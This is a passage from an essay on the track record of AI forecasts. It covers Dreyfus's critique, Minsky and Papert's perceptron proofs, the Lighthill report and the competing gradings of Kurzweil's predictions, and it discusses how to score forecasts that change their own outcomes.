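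Papert answered the argument about context with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. You can't find x until you know y, or y until you know x, but the equations are easy to solve together. This shows that mutual dependence doesn't make a problem logically impossible to solve, but not that anyone knew how to write such equations for English. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem, but denied that Dreyfus had helped explain it.

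In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with only one comment, Dreyfus's own line that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the state of chess programs in 1965, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, which is in the present tense. But the same paper lists chess among the activities in which significant progress must wait for a new kind of computer, and two years later a digital computer was playing what Papert called "creditably good tournament chess". The result didn't vindicate Simon and Newell either, since beating Dreyfus fell far short of winning the world championship, as they had predicted a computer would.

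Papert's own forecast of where progress would come from has aged badly in one respect. He made fun of "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were randomly connected, self-organizing or "merely unintelligible". He thought an intelligent system would need a great deal of knowledge, and that the field mainly lacked money and talented people. The systems that eventually mastered language do contain a great deal of knowledge, and they are very expensive. But they also start out with random connections, organize themselves through training, and are very hard to understand.

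Armstrong and colleagues report that Dreyfus later denied ever having called AI's achievements impossible, and they advise readers to ignore such reinterpretations and rely on the original text. The original text partly supports him. He never argued that no machine could be intelligent. In a 1967 article, which Papert quotes, he limited his claim to digital computers, and in 1965 he had granted that a computer could in principle calculate a whole game of chess. But he also described the digital computer as the only all-purpose information processor that anyone knew how to design "or even conceive". The difference between "impossible" and "impossible on any computer that anyone can conceive of" therefore mattered little to someone deciding in 1972 whether to fund AI research.

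### The premises in 1990 and in 2026

| What Dreyfus held | As of 1990 | As of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI has early successes and then stalls | Borne out for language, refuted for chess | Refuted as a lasting pattern |
| Computers cannot resolve the ambiguity of everyday language | Borne out | Refuted |
| Computers cannot use context without going in circles or listing endless facts | Undecided | Refuted |
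| People recognize things without an unconscious search, and computers cannot match this | Undecided | Undecided about people, refuted about computers |
| Digital computers cannot get there | Undecided | Refuted for the tasks he named in 1965 |

By 1990, chess programs had beaten grandmasters, though not the world champion. They did it mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, the method Dreyfus thought would fail. Translation programs, however, still produced rough drafts that people had to repair, and they couldn't be trusted to translate "pen" correctly in Bar-Hillel's example. The funding cuts of the 1970s also fit Dreyfus's account of large promises followed by disappointment.

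Several entries for 1990 are "undecided" because slow progress was weak evidence for Dreyfus's conclusion. Computers would have handled context badly in 1990 whether the problem was insoluble or just needed forty more years and far bigger machines. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations was therefore close to 1. Oettinger raised the same difficulty in his preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book, noting that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of "impenetrable barriers" when it might be normal for hard problems.

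By the late 1980s, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus were contrasting the founders' school, which relied on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, with a rival school that simulated the interactions of neurons and relied on statistics and learning. Researchers mostly ran these simulations on ordinary digital computers, so a failure of the founders' school no longer counted against digital computers in general.

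Language models come from this second tradition. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make it better at predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, without anyone supplying a rule for "pen" or a list of the sizes of toy boxes. When the finished model processes Bar-Hillel's story, it first assigns each word a provisional list of numbers, then revises each list in light of the others, repeating this through dozens of layers. Much as in Papert's equations, no word has to be settled before the rest, and by the end the numbers for "pen" reflect the toy box and the little boy. Current models translate the sentence and far harder ones correctly.

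A defender of Dreyfus could say that this proves him right, since the founders' methods never mastered language and something more like a brain was needed. That argument has considerable merit. If the table covered only programs with hand-written rules, most of the entries for 2026 would read "borne out", with chess as the main exception. But Dreyfus made his claim about digital computers, which language models run on. Only his broadest claim from 1972, that AI can never be *completely* realized, is still undecided, partly because nothing short of complete success could count against it.

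Dreyfus and the founders of AI both assumed that a computer can do only what someone has first described precisely, and Dreyfus relied on this assumption to argue from the failure of one method to the failure of every method. The Dartmouth organizers conjectured that people could describe intelligence precisely, and concluded that machines could have it. Dreyfus correctly saw that people cannot describe how they understand a sentence or recognize a face, and concluded that digital machines could never do these things. He was wrong about the machines because training lets them pick up abilities that nobody can describe. The founders were right that machines could have these abilities, but wrong that people could describe them precisely.

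An accuracy score would not show this. Suppose a grader reads Dreyfus as giving a 5 percent chance that computers would translate everyday prose well by 1990, and the same chance for 2026, and reads the founders as giving 95 percent for both dates. Dreyfus scores 0.0025 on the first question and 0.9025 on the second, where lower is better. The founders get the same scores in the opposite order, so both sides average about 0.45. Answering 50 percent to both questions would have scored better, at 0.25.

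### Was Dreyfus right for the right reasons?

Armstrong and colleagues judge that Dreyfus was often right, and "right for the right reasons", especially about ambiguity. They think his main fault was pushing his predictions to extremes, as when he wrote that the boundary of what computers could do might be near. They point out that by 2014 computers could beat everyone at chess and translate most passages understandably, and had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They also think a reader in 1965 would have been justified in doubting Dreyfus, because he was an outsider whose claims rested mainly on his own judgment, while the Dartmouth organizers had built computers and founded fields of research. They write that the Dartmouth predictions should have been much more reliable than his by all reasonable measures.

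They propose that anyone grading an old prediction should set aside everything that happened afterwards. This is a sound rule, and they follow it fairly well with the Dartmouth proposal. They note, for instance, that even in 1955 a critic could have pointed to the tiny memory of the IBM 701 and asked whether the brain really wasted most of its processing. Their only real complaint is that the organizers should have expressed more doubt.

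They are less strict with Dreyfus. They call his predictions "astoundingly prescient", a judgment nobody could have made in 1965, and the outcome probably also influenced which reasons they chose as the right ones. Fischhoff's students rated a fact as more relevant when it fitted the ending they had been given. By 2014, AI had had trouble with language for fifty years, so the pages on ambiguity naturally stood out. A reader in 2026 is more likely to notice Bar-Hillel's word "imaginable".

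Dreyfus also didn't rely mainly on his own judgment. On translation, he mostly quotes Bar-Hillel and Oettinger, who were among the best-informed people in the field. He also quotes Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth organizers, who thought that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer from any that existed, and a 1962 memo in which Newell admitted that most of the problems in organizing his programs were still unsolved. Armstrong and colleagues themselves advise people to judge a non-expert's prediction without knowing who wrote it, and anyone who did that with the pages on translation would have found experts on Dreyfus's side.

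The comparison is also unfair because the two documents were written ten years apart. The Dartmouth organizers had no record of AI forecasts to learn from in 1955, but by 1965 there was a record, and it was poor. One researcher had promised in 1957 that a machine would read a whole printed page at a glance within about two years. Another had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Neither forecast had come true. Still, an outside view was available even in 1955. In the discussion below *AI prediction case study 1*, an online version of the Dartmouth analysis by Armstrong and colleagues, one reader suggests comparing the proposal with other ambitious research projects, whose planners tend to fit their estimates to the time and money available.

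Judged only by what people knew in 1965, Dreyfus's reasons were better on some questions than on others. They were good on translation, where he had a specific obstacle, a clear example and the agreement of specialists. Together these made it likely that high-quality automatic translation was many years away.

Dreyfus was luckier about chess. He was right that no computer would be champion by 1967, but he thought this was because strong play needs a human feel for the whole board. In 1997 a computer beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, with the help of a search through some 200 million positions a second. The forecast was sound even without the bad explanation, because programs that lost to beginners in 1960 were very unlikely to beat the world champion seven years later. But anyone who trusted the explanation would have been wrong about the next thirty years.

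Dreyfus's claim about all digital computers had weak support even at the time. Papert was already asking about bigger machines, and Dreyfus himself described a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that came up with its own features for telling letters apart. Earlier programs had needed a person to supply these features. Dreyfus wrote that it showed the problem to be "partially soluble", but he set the program aside, in part because it could recognize only five letters.

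## Perceptrons and the Lighthill report

Dreyfus wrote as an outsider, but the next two skeptical verdicts came from people funders took seriously. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of a simple learning machine, and suggested that more elaborate versions would lead nowhere. In 1973 a report by the British mathematician James Lighthill concluded that the central part of AI research was failing. Both lines of research then stagnated for about a decade. This doesn't prove the skeptics right, because a skeptic who persuades funders to stop paying for research can make a forecast of failure come true, even if the research would otherwise have succeeded.

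### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In its simplest form, the machine multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. Rosenblatt claimed that it would learn to recognize patterns after a finite number of adjustments. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran quotes Minsky as saying he didn't believe this at first. Rosenblatt was right, provided that some setting of the weights can do the task.

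For some tasks, no setting of the weights and threshold works, so training can't succeed. The simplest is exclusive-or, which means switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The machine must stay off when both inputs are off, so t can't be below zero. It must switch on for either input alone, so a and b must each be greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t isn't negative, so the machine also switches on when both inputs are on, when it should stay off.

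One extra unit between the inputs and the output, known as a hidden unit, solves the problem. Let both weights be 1 and the output threshold 0.5. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and it then takes 2 off the total:

| Inputs | Direct total | From the hidden unit | Final total | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| One on | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
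| Both on | 2 | −2 | 0 | Off |

Minsky and Papert studied a larger machine that takes a grid of squares as input. Each of its fixed detectors covers some of the squares, and a single layer of adjustable weights combines the detectors' outputs. They proved that the machine can compute parity, which is whether the number of lit squares is odd, only if at least one detector covers every square. (With two squares, parity is exclusive-or.) Telling whether a figure is in one piece also takes detectors that cover more squares as the grid grows, and on a 100 by 100 grid some must cover many hundreds. The perceptron was appealing because it combined many small, local observations, and it loses that advantage on these tasks.

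The proofs are correct, but people disagreed about how much they mattered. Minsky and Papert pointed out that ordinary computer programs do both tasks easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people also can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Block also said that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single-layer machine as only a first step.

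### The hunch about multilayer networks

Researchers already knew in the 1960s that hidden units would make perceptrons more powerful, but they lacked a good way to train such networks. When a single-layer machine makes a mistake, it is clear which weights to change. With hidden units, the error might come from any layer, and nobody had a reliable rule for working out how much each weight contributed to it.

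The proofs didn't cover multilayer networks, and Minsky and Papert said little about them. They saw no reason to think the virtues of the single-layer machine would carry over, and they reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". But they considered confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in multilayer machines.

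The hunch was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden units. The method replaces the on-off switch with a smooth response, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. It then works backward from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight slightly. Their networks learned exclusive-or and parity, among other tasks. From about 2012, much larger networks of this general kind, trained on far more data, became the dominant method in image recognition and then in language. This approach is called deep learning, and all the leading AI systems of 2026 use it.

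Minsky and Papert were right to be cautious on one point, because backpropagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's and can settle on weights that don't work well. In practice, it usually works well enough anyway.

The book's proofs deserve full marks, but its hunch about multilayer machines should be graded separately. The hunch had some support, because several groups had tried for years to train such machines without much success, but their failures were better evidence that the problem was hard than that it was hopeless. Minsky and Papert deserve credit for calling it a hunch, though many readers treated it as part of the proof.

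### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill was a leading expert on fluid flow and held a famous chair of mathematics at Cambridge. The Science Research Council, which funded British university science, asked him for an independent view of AI. The council published his survey, with comments by four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines for practical jobs such as reading printed text or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them. He identified it mainly with building robots, but also included programs that solved puzzles or moved imaginary blocks around a table. He found progress in A and C respectable but disappointing. He thought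 the results in B were so poor that they cast doubt on whether AI was a single field.

Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointments. This is the rapid growth in the number of combinations a program must consider as a problem gets bigger. If a robot chooses among ten actions at each step and its computer can check a million plans a second, checking all 10¹⁰ ten-step plans takes just under three hours. Checking all 10²⁰ twenty-step plans takes about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster can manage only three more steps in the same time. Lighthill therefore thought that better hardware would help little, and that programs succeeded only when people supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem.

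Lighthill predicted that over the next twenty-five years, work in categories A and C would advance by moving closer to engineering, psychology and biology. He expected category B to lose prestige and then funding, and AI to eventually break apart as a field. He also reported a widely held view that nobody would build a highly general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century.

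### The replies and the funding

In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. His opponents were Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh; the psychologist Richard Gregory; and John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organizers.

McCarthy put his case against Lighthill's survey in writing in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974). His main objection was that the three categories left out the purpose of AI, which he saw as studying how any problem solver, whether made of neurons or transistors, can represent and use information. He thought this was worth studying apart from any help it gave to factories or brain science. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that much of their work was finding ways to reduce it.

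Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that used conventional engineering rather than AI. McCarthy answered that the system relied on radio signals and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it, he said, would require AI. This is a good answer to Lighthill's example, but it doesn't show that AI was close to landing a plane on such a strip, and McCarthy admitted that the techniques for a similar problem, driving a car, were "not nearly ready". He also complained that too many of his colleagues wrote papers announcing that a program had done something new without explaining how it worked.

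An introduction to the online edition of the Lighthill Report says that it caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and the council, which lasted almost a decade. Funders cut robotics in particular. Research continued on a smaller scale, and the next attempt at a major program came only after a review meeting in September 1982, which led to AI's inclusion in the government-backed Alvey Programme. The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* divides the department's history into four periods, the first of which ends with the report.

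### Did these verdicts cause the decline?

Minsky seemed sure of the effect of *Perceptrons*. In an interview published in 1981, he said researchers had written several thousand papers on perceptrons by 1969, but "our book put a stop to those". Stephen Grossberg, then working on neural networks at MIT, also remembered a dampening effect. Minsky and Papert partly intended this because they thought the research was wasting money. Yet in *One AI or Many?*, his 1988 essay on the Daily Papert website, Papert makes fun of the standard history as a romantic story with the air of a fairy tale. By then neural networks were back in fashion, and Olazaran suspects that both men had reason to play down their part.

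The dates suggest that the book was not the only cause of the field's decline. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding for neural networks in 1966 and turned to robotics. Bernard Widrow, who led another of the main groups, had already moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Minsky may still have contributed to the decline before then, because he had been making the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s.

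Olazaran's later journal article on the controversy puts more weight on the rise of symbolic AI, the founders' rule-based approach. Its supporters were winning money and positions, and it suited them to treat a result about single-layer machines as if it applied to all neural networks. On this account, the book mattered because it was useful to powerful people. That explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that the proofs settled the matter, though it leaves open how much difference the book made.

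There is a similar disagreement about Lighthill. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered him beforehand, so the report was partly a result of official doubts as well as a cause of them. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council seems to have been worried about costs. American funding for robotics also fell in the 1970s. Olazaran links this to Lighthill, but the US Congress had already used the Pentagon's 1970 budget to require that military research have a direct military use. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, warns that AI insiders wrote most histories of these declines, usually from an American point of view. They may find it more comfortable to blame an unsympathetic outsider than their own failed promises.

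### Scoring a forecast that changes its own outcome

A forecast is self-fulfilling if making it helps cause what it predicts. The ordinary Brier score does not account for this. Suppose a skeptic gives a line of research a 90 percent chance of stalling, funders read the forecast and withdraw, and the research stalls. The skeptic scores 0.01, close to perfect.

A fairer method is to estimate the chance, c, that the research would have stalled if everyone had ignored the forecast, then calculate the expected Brier score using c as the true chance. If c is 80 percent, the skeptic's expected score is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81, or 0.17, which still beats the 0.25 for answering 50 percent. If c is 30 percent, the expected score is 0.57. Nobody can observe c, so a grader should try a range of values and withhold a verdict if it would change within that range. This method also keeps skeptics from losing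 marks when their warnings lead engineers to fix a problem.

The best evidence about c comes from places and times that the forecast didn't reach. For perceptrons, c was probably high. The main American groups were already leaving, and nobody had a good training method. Hardware was also an obstacle. A reader commenting on *The perceptron controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that neural networks twenty years earlier would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's Navy funding, thought a larger machine would have been pointless at the time. On the other hand, exclusive-or needs only a tiny network, and Wikipedia's *AI winter* notes that Paul Werbos discovered backpropagation during the lean years. With more money and people, the field might have adopted backpropagation a decade sooner, even if impressive results still had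 to wait for better computers.

A high c means only that the stagnation would probably have happened anyway. The skeptics also need to have explained it. If multilayer networks were sterile, they should have stayed useless as computers improved, but if they were just too early, they should have recovered. As with the slow progress that Dreyfus relied on, the stagnation of the 1970s fitted both explanations, but the revival of the 1980s strongly favored the second. Minsky and Papert therefore deserve credit for what they proved about single-layer machines, and very little for predicting the stagnation.

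Lighthill's forecast is easier to test because it covered the whole world, though he acknowledged that his readers could influence only what happened in Britain. No general-purpose robot had appeared anywhere by 1997, even in the United States and Japan, where the council had no power. The American successes of the 1980s were mostly programs filled with expert knowledge about narrow subjects, as he had expected. So a good part of his forecast would probably have come true without the British cuts, though his influence abroad weakens the comparison. His prediction that AI would break apart was less accurate. Specialists in vision, speech and robotics drifted apart, but the field survived and later grew enormously.

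Lighthill's explanation also held up less well than his forecast. The combinatorial explosion does defeat programs that check every possibility, but training a neural network improves its weights step by step without listing the possibilities, and faster computers help a great deal. It is unclear how much the argument influenced him. Agar traces Lighthill's criticisms to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he might well have condemned category B even if its programs had coped better with large problems.

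Lighthill said in a 1986 interview that "the development of AI has been very much as I forecast". In Britain, at least, his forecast held partly because the council had acted on his report.

### Boosters who attract the money

A booster's forecast can also fulfill itself, by attracting the money that makes it true. This is plausible in AI because the field's growth has depended largely on public investment, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) observes.

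Suppose a booster gives an 80 percent chance that machines will read handwritten checks within five years. The forecast persuades a bank to spend $50 million on the problem, and the machines work on time, so the booster's Brier score is 0.04. If the bank had ignored the forecast, the chance of success by that date might have been 10 percent, and the booster's expected score would have been 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.64, or 0.58.

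That would be too harsh if the booster argued that the problem needed only $50 million and that a bank would pay. Those reasons explain the outcome, including the money, so the booster deserves credit for saying both that the task was possible and when it would be done. If the booster said nothing about money, the success still supports the claim that the task was possible, but not the claim about the date. A finished machine proves that it was possible, because no amount of money can make an impossible one work. A stalled project is poor evidence for the skeptic's claim that the goal was impossible, since cutting off money can stop research that would have worked.

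Attracting money doesn't guarantee success either. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, which predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied making the statements it attributed to him. Charles Rosen, one of Shakey's builders, thought much of the article was "rubbish" but was pleased with the notoriety, and Olazaran believes that it helped the group get funding. Shakey never became able to grease a car, and the funders cut off the money later in the 1970s.

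## Ray Kurzweil's predictions and the people who graded them

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer engineer, has been one of the most prominent AI boosters since the 1990s. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short, dated statements. Although such statements should be easy to check, three gradings of his accuracy differ widely. Kurzweil gave himself 86 percent in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), a panel of volunteers gave him 42 percent in a grading by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, and Dan Luu, a software engineer, gave him 7 percent in 2022. Armstrong later recruited another panel to grade the predictions about 2019, and it scored them at 24 percent.

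| Result | Predictions graded | What counted as right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 86 percent | 147 for 2009, from the 1999 book | Correct, or likely to come true within a few years |
| 42 percent | 172 for 2009, from the same book | True or weakly true by 2011 |
| 7 percent | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019, from a Wikipedia list | True as written |
| 24 percent | 105 for 2019, from the 1999 book | True or weakly true in 2019 |

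### How the graders counted

Kurzweil rated 115 of his 147 predictions entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86 percent combines the first two groups. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier tally, in which he found only 108 predictions in the same book and counted 102 of them, or 94 percent, as correct. He still quoted the 86 percent in an interview with Fortune (2017), where he named self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss.

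Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. Each volunteer rated at least ten, and one rated them all. Of the 531 ratings, about three per statement, 146 were "true", 82 "weakly true", 58 "cannot decide", 73 "weakly false" and 172 "false". The 42 percent is therefore the share of ratings, not predictions, that were "true" or "weakly true". The exact figure is 42.9 percent, and the 42 comes from adding two rounded numbers. Giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by about a percentage point.

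A separate group of volunteers, on the website Youtopia, graded the predictions much more harshly. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) reports that they rated 30 percent of the predictions at least weakly true and 57 percent at least weakly false. This trial was neither blinded nor randomized, so it deserves less weight.

Luu graded a different set of predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86 percent figure and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu checked that list. Reading each entry literally, Luu accepted 4 of 59, or 7 of 62 on a looser count. This shows that the list didn't support the 86 percent figure, but not that Kurzweil misgraded his own 147 predictions. Luu also declined to look up three entries, on nanotechnology and small flying vehicles, because the others had done so badly. That's a poor reason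 to skip them, though the score would have stayed far below 86 percent even if all three were correct.

Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements from Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. According to Slashdot's summary of Armstrong's results, 12 percent were true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. Luu objects that such totals mean little when volunteers can skip statements, and prefers to average each statement's ratings on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Only 3 of the 105 averages then round to "true".

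But 24 of the volunteers rated every statement and supplied more than four-fifths of the ratings, so skipping probably didn't distort the totals much. Averaging is also a very strict test. If 29 of 34 people call a statement true and 5 call it false, the average is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 seem to have been clearly worse than those for 2009, as you'd expect if he was too optimistic about the pace of change and the error grew with time.

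### How the rules change the score

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 "intelligent roads", which would communicate with driverless cars, would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counts these as two predictions. One of the volunteers said in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* that they had marked the first false and the second true. The split gives Kurzweil half marks for a failed forecast that would earn nothing if graded as a whole. Another commenter defended the split, correctly noting that the two claims are logically independent. But anyone who expected no change would also have been right about local roads, so getting that half right shows no skill.

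Kurzweil also splits sentences when grading his own predictions. He predicted that virtually all communication would be digital and encrypted, with keys available to government authorities. He marked the part about encryption "partially correct" and counted the part about keys as a separate prediction, which he marked "correct".

Grading a compound prediction only as a whole can be just as misleading as splitting it. Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms (programs that improve solutions by mutating and recombining them) would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marks this false because the "and" requires both parts to be true. Yet neural networks dominated AI by 2019, and a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote in 2020 that people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. The neural-net part of this prediction is better evidence of foresight than most of the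 predictions Luu accepted.

Leniency about dates matters especially when growth is exponential. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine managed about an eighth of that, and IBM was building one due to reach the target in 2012. Kurzweil defended his prediction as only a few years off. If speeds double every year, a machine with an eighth of the target speed is three years behind, so "slightly late" and "wrong by a factor of eight" describe the same error. The prediction is therefore false if the cutoff is 2011 but roughly true if it is 2012. Many of Kurzweil's predictions also stay true once they come true, so his score tends to rise the longer a grader waits.

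The score for a vague prediction depends on how the grader reads it. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "cables are disappearing". He marked this correct because wireless devices were spreading and he hadn't said that cables would be gone. Luu marked it wrong because cables hadn't come close to disappearing even in 2022. Both readings are reasonable, and a grader who can't choose between them should leave the prediction out.

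Graders also need to consider how obvious a prediction was. Luu notes that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly safe bets, such as that there would be no global economic collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used in 2019. Armstrong's volunteers rated 105 statements for 2019, and the one they rated truest was that the human underclass would still be an issue. To judge how much skill such predictions show, a grader needs to know what other people expected in 1999. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading the book in high school and noting in the margins whether each prediction seemed right, and offered to look for the copy. The notes would show only what one teenager expected, but they would be free of hindsight.

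### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. For any information technology, this law means that capacity and price-performance grow exponentially, doubling in a fixed time. He attributes this growth to engineers using each generation of technology to build the next. A technology eventually reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, but this pushes researchers to find a replacement, and the overall growth continues. For computing he claims even faster, "doubly exponential" growth, in which the doubling time also shrinks. He traces this trend back to the 1890 US census and says that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression disturbed it.

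Kurzweil also puts the evolution of life on the same accelerating path as technology. His "Law of Time and Chaos" extends the idea to the history of the universe.

Armstrong and colleagues examine both versions using their own method, the counterfactual resiliency check. People who project a trend forward often can't say what causes it, so a grader has no stated assumptions to test. Instead, the grader imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the trend would still have appeared. If it wouldn't have, the law is wrong, the usual account of history is wrong, or the law depends on an unstated assumption.

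The cosmic version of Kurzweil's law holds up poorly because accidents could have moved the points on his curve. Meteor impacts or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions or billions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a second, deadlier Black Death might have wrecked Europe before the Renaissance. Small, isolated populations can even lose technologies they once had. Anyone who thinks the law fixes the timing of events on the curve must believe that no such accident could have mattered much, which contradicts a great deal of biology and history. Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law, and they suggest treating it as a literary device.

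The computing version does much better. It is hard to imagine a plausible history in which technological civilization continued for the past fifty years without computers improving exponentially. The trend survived several changes of technology, so removing any one invention probably wouldn't have stopped it. The computing version may still have a hidden assumption, a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

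But the check depends on the grader's judgment of which histories are plausible. It also tests whether a trend could easily have failed in the past, not whether it will last. Growth that no war or depression could interrupt may still reach physical limits.

### Luu's case against the method

Luu argues that Kurzweil could have known about those limits. For decades, making transistors smaller had also cut the power each one used, so chips could run faster without overheating. Around 2000, engineers widely expected this to end soon, and Luu recalls that even undergraduate classes taught this. Kurzweil was then predicting that growth would speed up. Luu thinks he studied the shape of the curve while ignoring the mechanism that produced it.

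Luu also accuses him of rounding up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual rise would exceed a year, so people could put off death indefinitely. The actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and most of the worldwide rise came from preventing early deaths. By 2016, 15 years after the original prediction, Kurzweil had postponed the date by 18 years, from 2011 to 2029.

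Kurzweil was one of several futurists Luu took from a Wikipedia list. Among those whose predictions were definite enough to score, the best got 10 percent right. Luu thinks they failed because they applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew little about the subjects and didn't learn from their mistakes. For contrast, Luu looked at Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, who got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right. Luu also says some of Yegge's other forecasts were right for the reasons he gave, which reveals more about a forecaster than a run of correct guesses. But Luu picked Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, and admits that this could bias the comparison.

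Bryan Caplan, an economist who mostly bets against other people's extreme claims, had the highest score in Luu's study, 23 out of 23. He chose his bets well, but also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left one month after that deadline. Luu points out that Caplan's approach can't predict a big change until the change is already very likely. An AI skeptic could use it to build an excellent record and still miss every breakthrough.

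Luu was partly responding to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, published earlier in 2022. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked a research firm to grade nonfiction predictions by three science fiction writers. Nearly all the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov got 44 percent right, Arthur C. Clarke 47 percent and Robert Heinlein 32 percent.

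These figures leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Luu objects that near misses should count as misses. But even if every excluded case counted as wrong, the three would score 35, 40 and 28 percent, far above Luu's figure for Kurzweil. Part of that gap comes from looser grading, since the firm accepted some statements that Luu considers too vague to be predictions.

Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". He argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he wanted to know whether long-range forecasting is hopeless. He thinks that even a 50 percent hit rate on hard questions would justify taking such forecasts seriously. Luu wanted to know whether Kurzweil's forecasting method deserves trust. A hit rate between 7 and 42 percent could support both conclusions.

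Armstrong and colleagues call 42 percent impressive, given how specific many of the predictions were, and think it validates Kurzweil's model of exponential growth. They trust his personal judgment less, because someone who marks his own work so generously isn't making good use of feedback. That criticism is fair, but they give the model too much credit, because a correct prediction supports the model only if the prediction depended on exponential growth.

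Chess is a good example of one that did. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. One did in 1997, using the kind of fast search that cheaper computing makes possible. He also expected lattices of carbon nanotubes to be the main material for computing by 2019, but they never replaced silicon. The commenter who praised the prediction about neural networks thought Kurzweil had generally done better on software than on hardware, which is awkward for a theory that rests mainly on hardware.

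### The date of 2029

Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges hold typed conversations with people and machines and try to tell them apart. Kurzweil treats passing it as the sign of human-level intelligence. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on the prediction, with detailed rules. As of late 2026, 2029 no longer looks outlandish.

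In a film that Kurzweil made, a machine fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the bet, but Kurzweil says that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by centuries. He has a point, and a grader can allow for it by treating each year as a separate question. Suppose that for each year from 2029 to 2040, Kurzweil gives a 90 percent chance that a machine will have passed by the end of that year, and a skeptic gives 5 percent. If one passes in 2033, Kurzweil's average Brier score is 0.28 and the skeptic's is 0.60, where lower is better. But the result depends on the last year included, and if that were 2032, the skeptic's score would be almost perfect.

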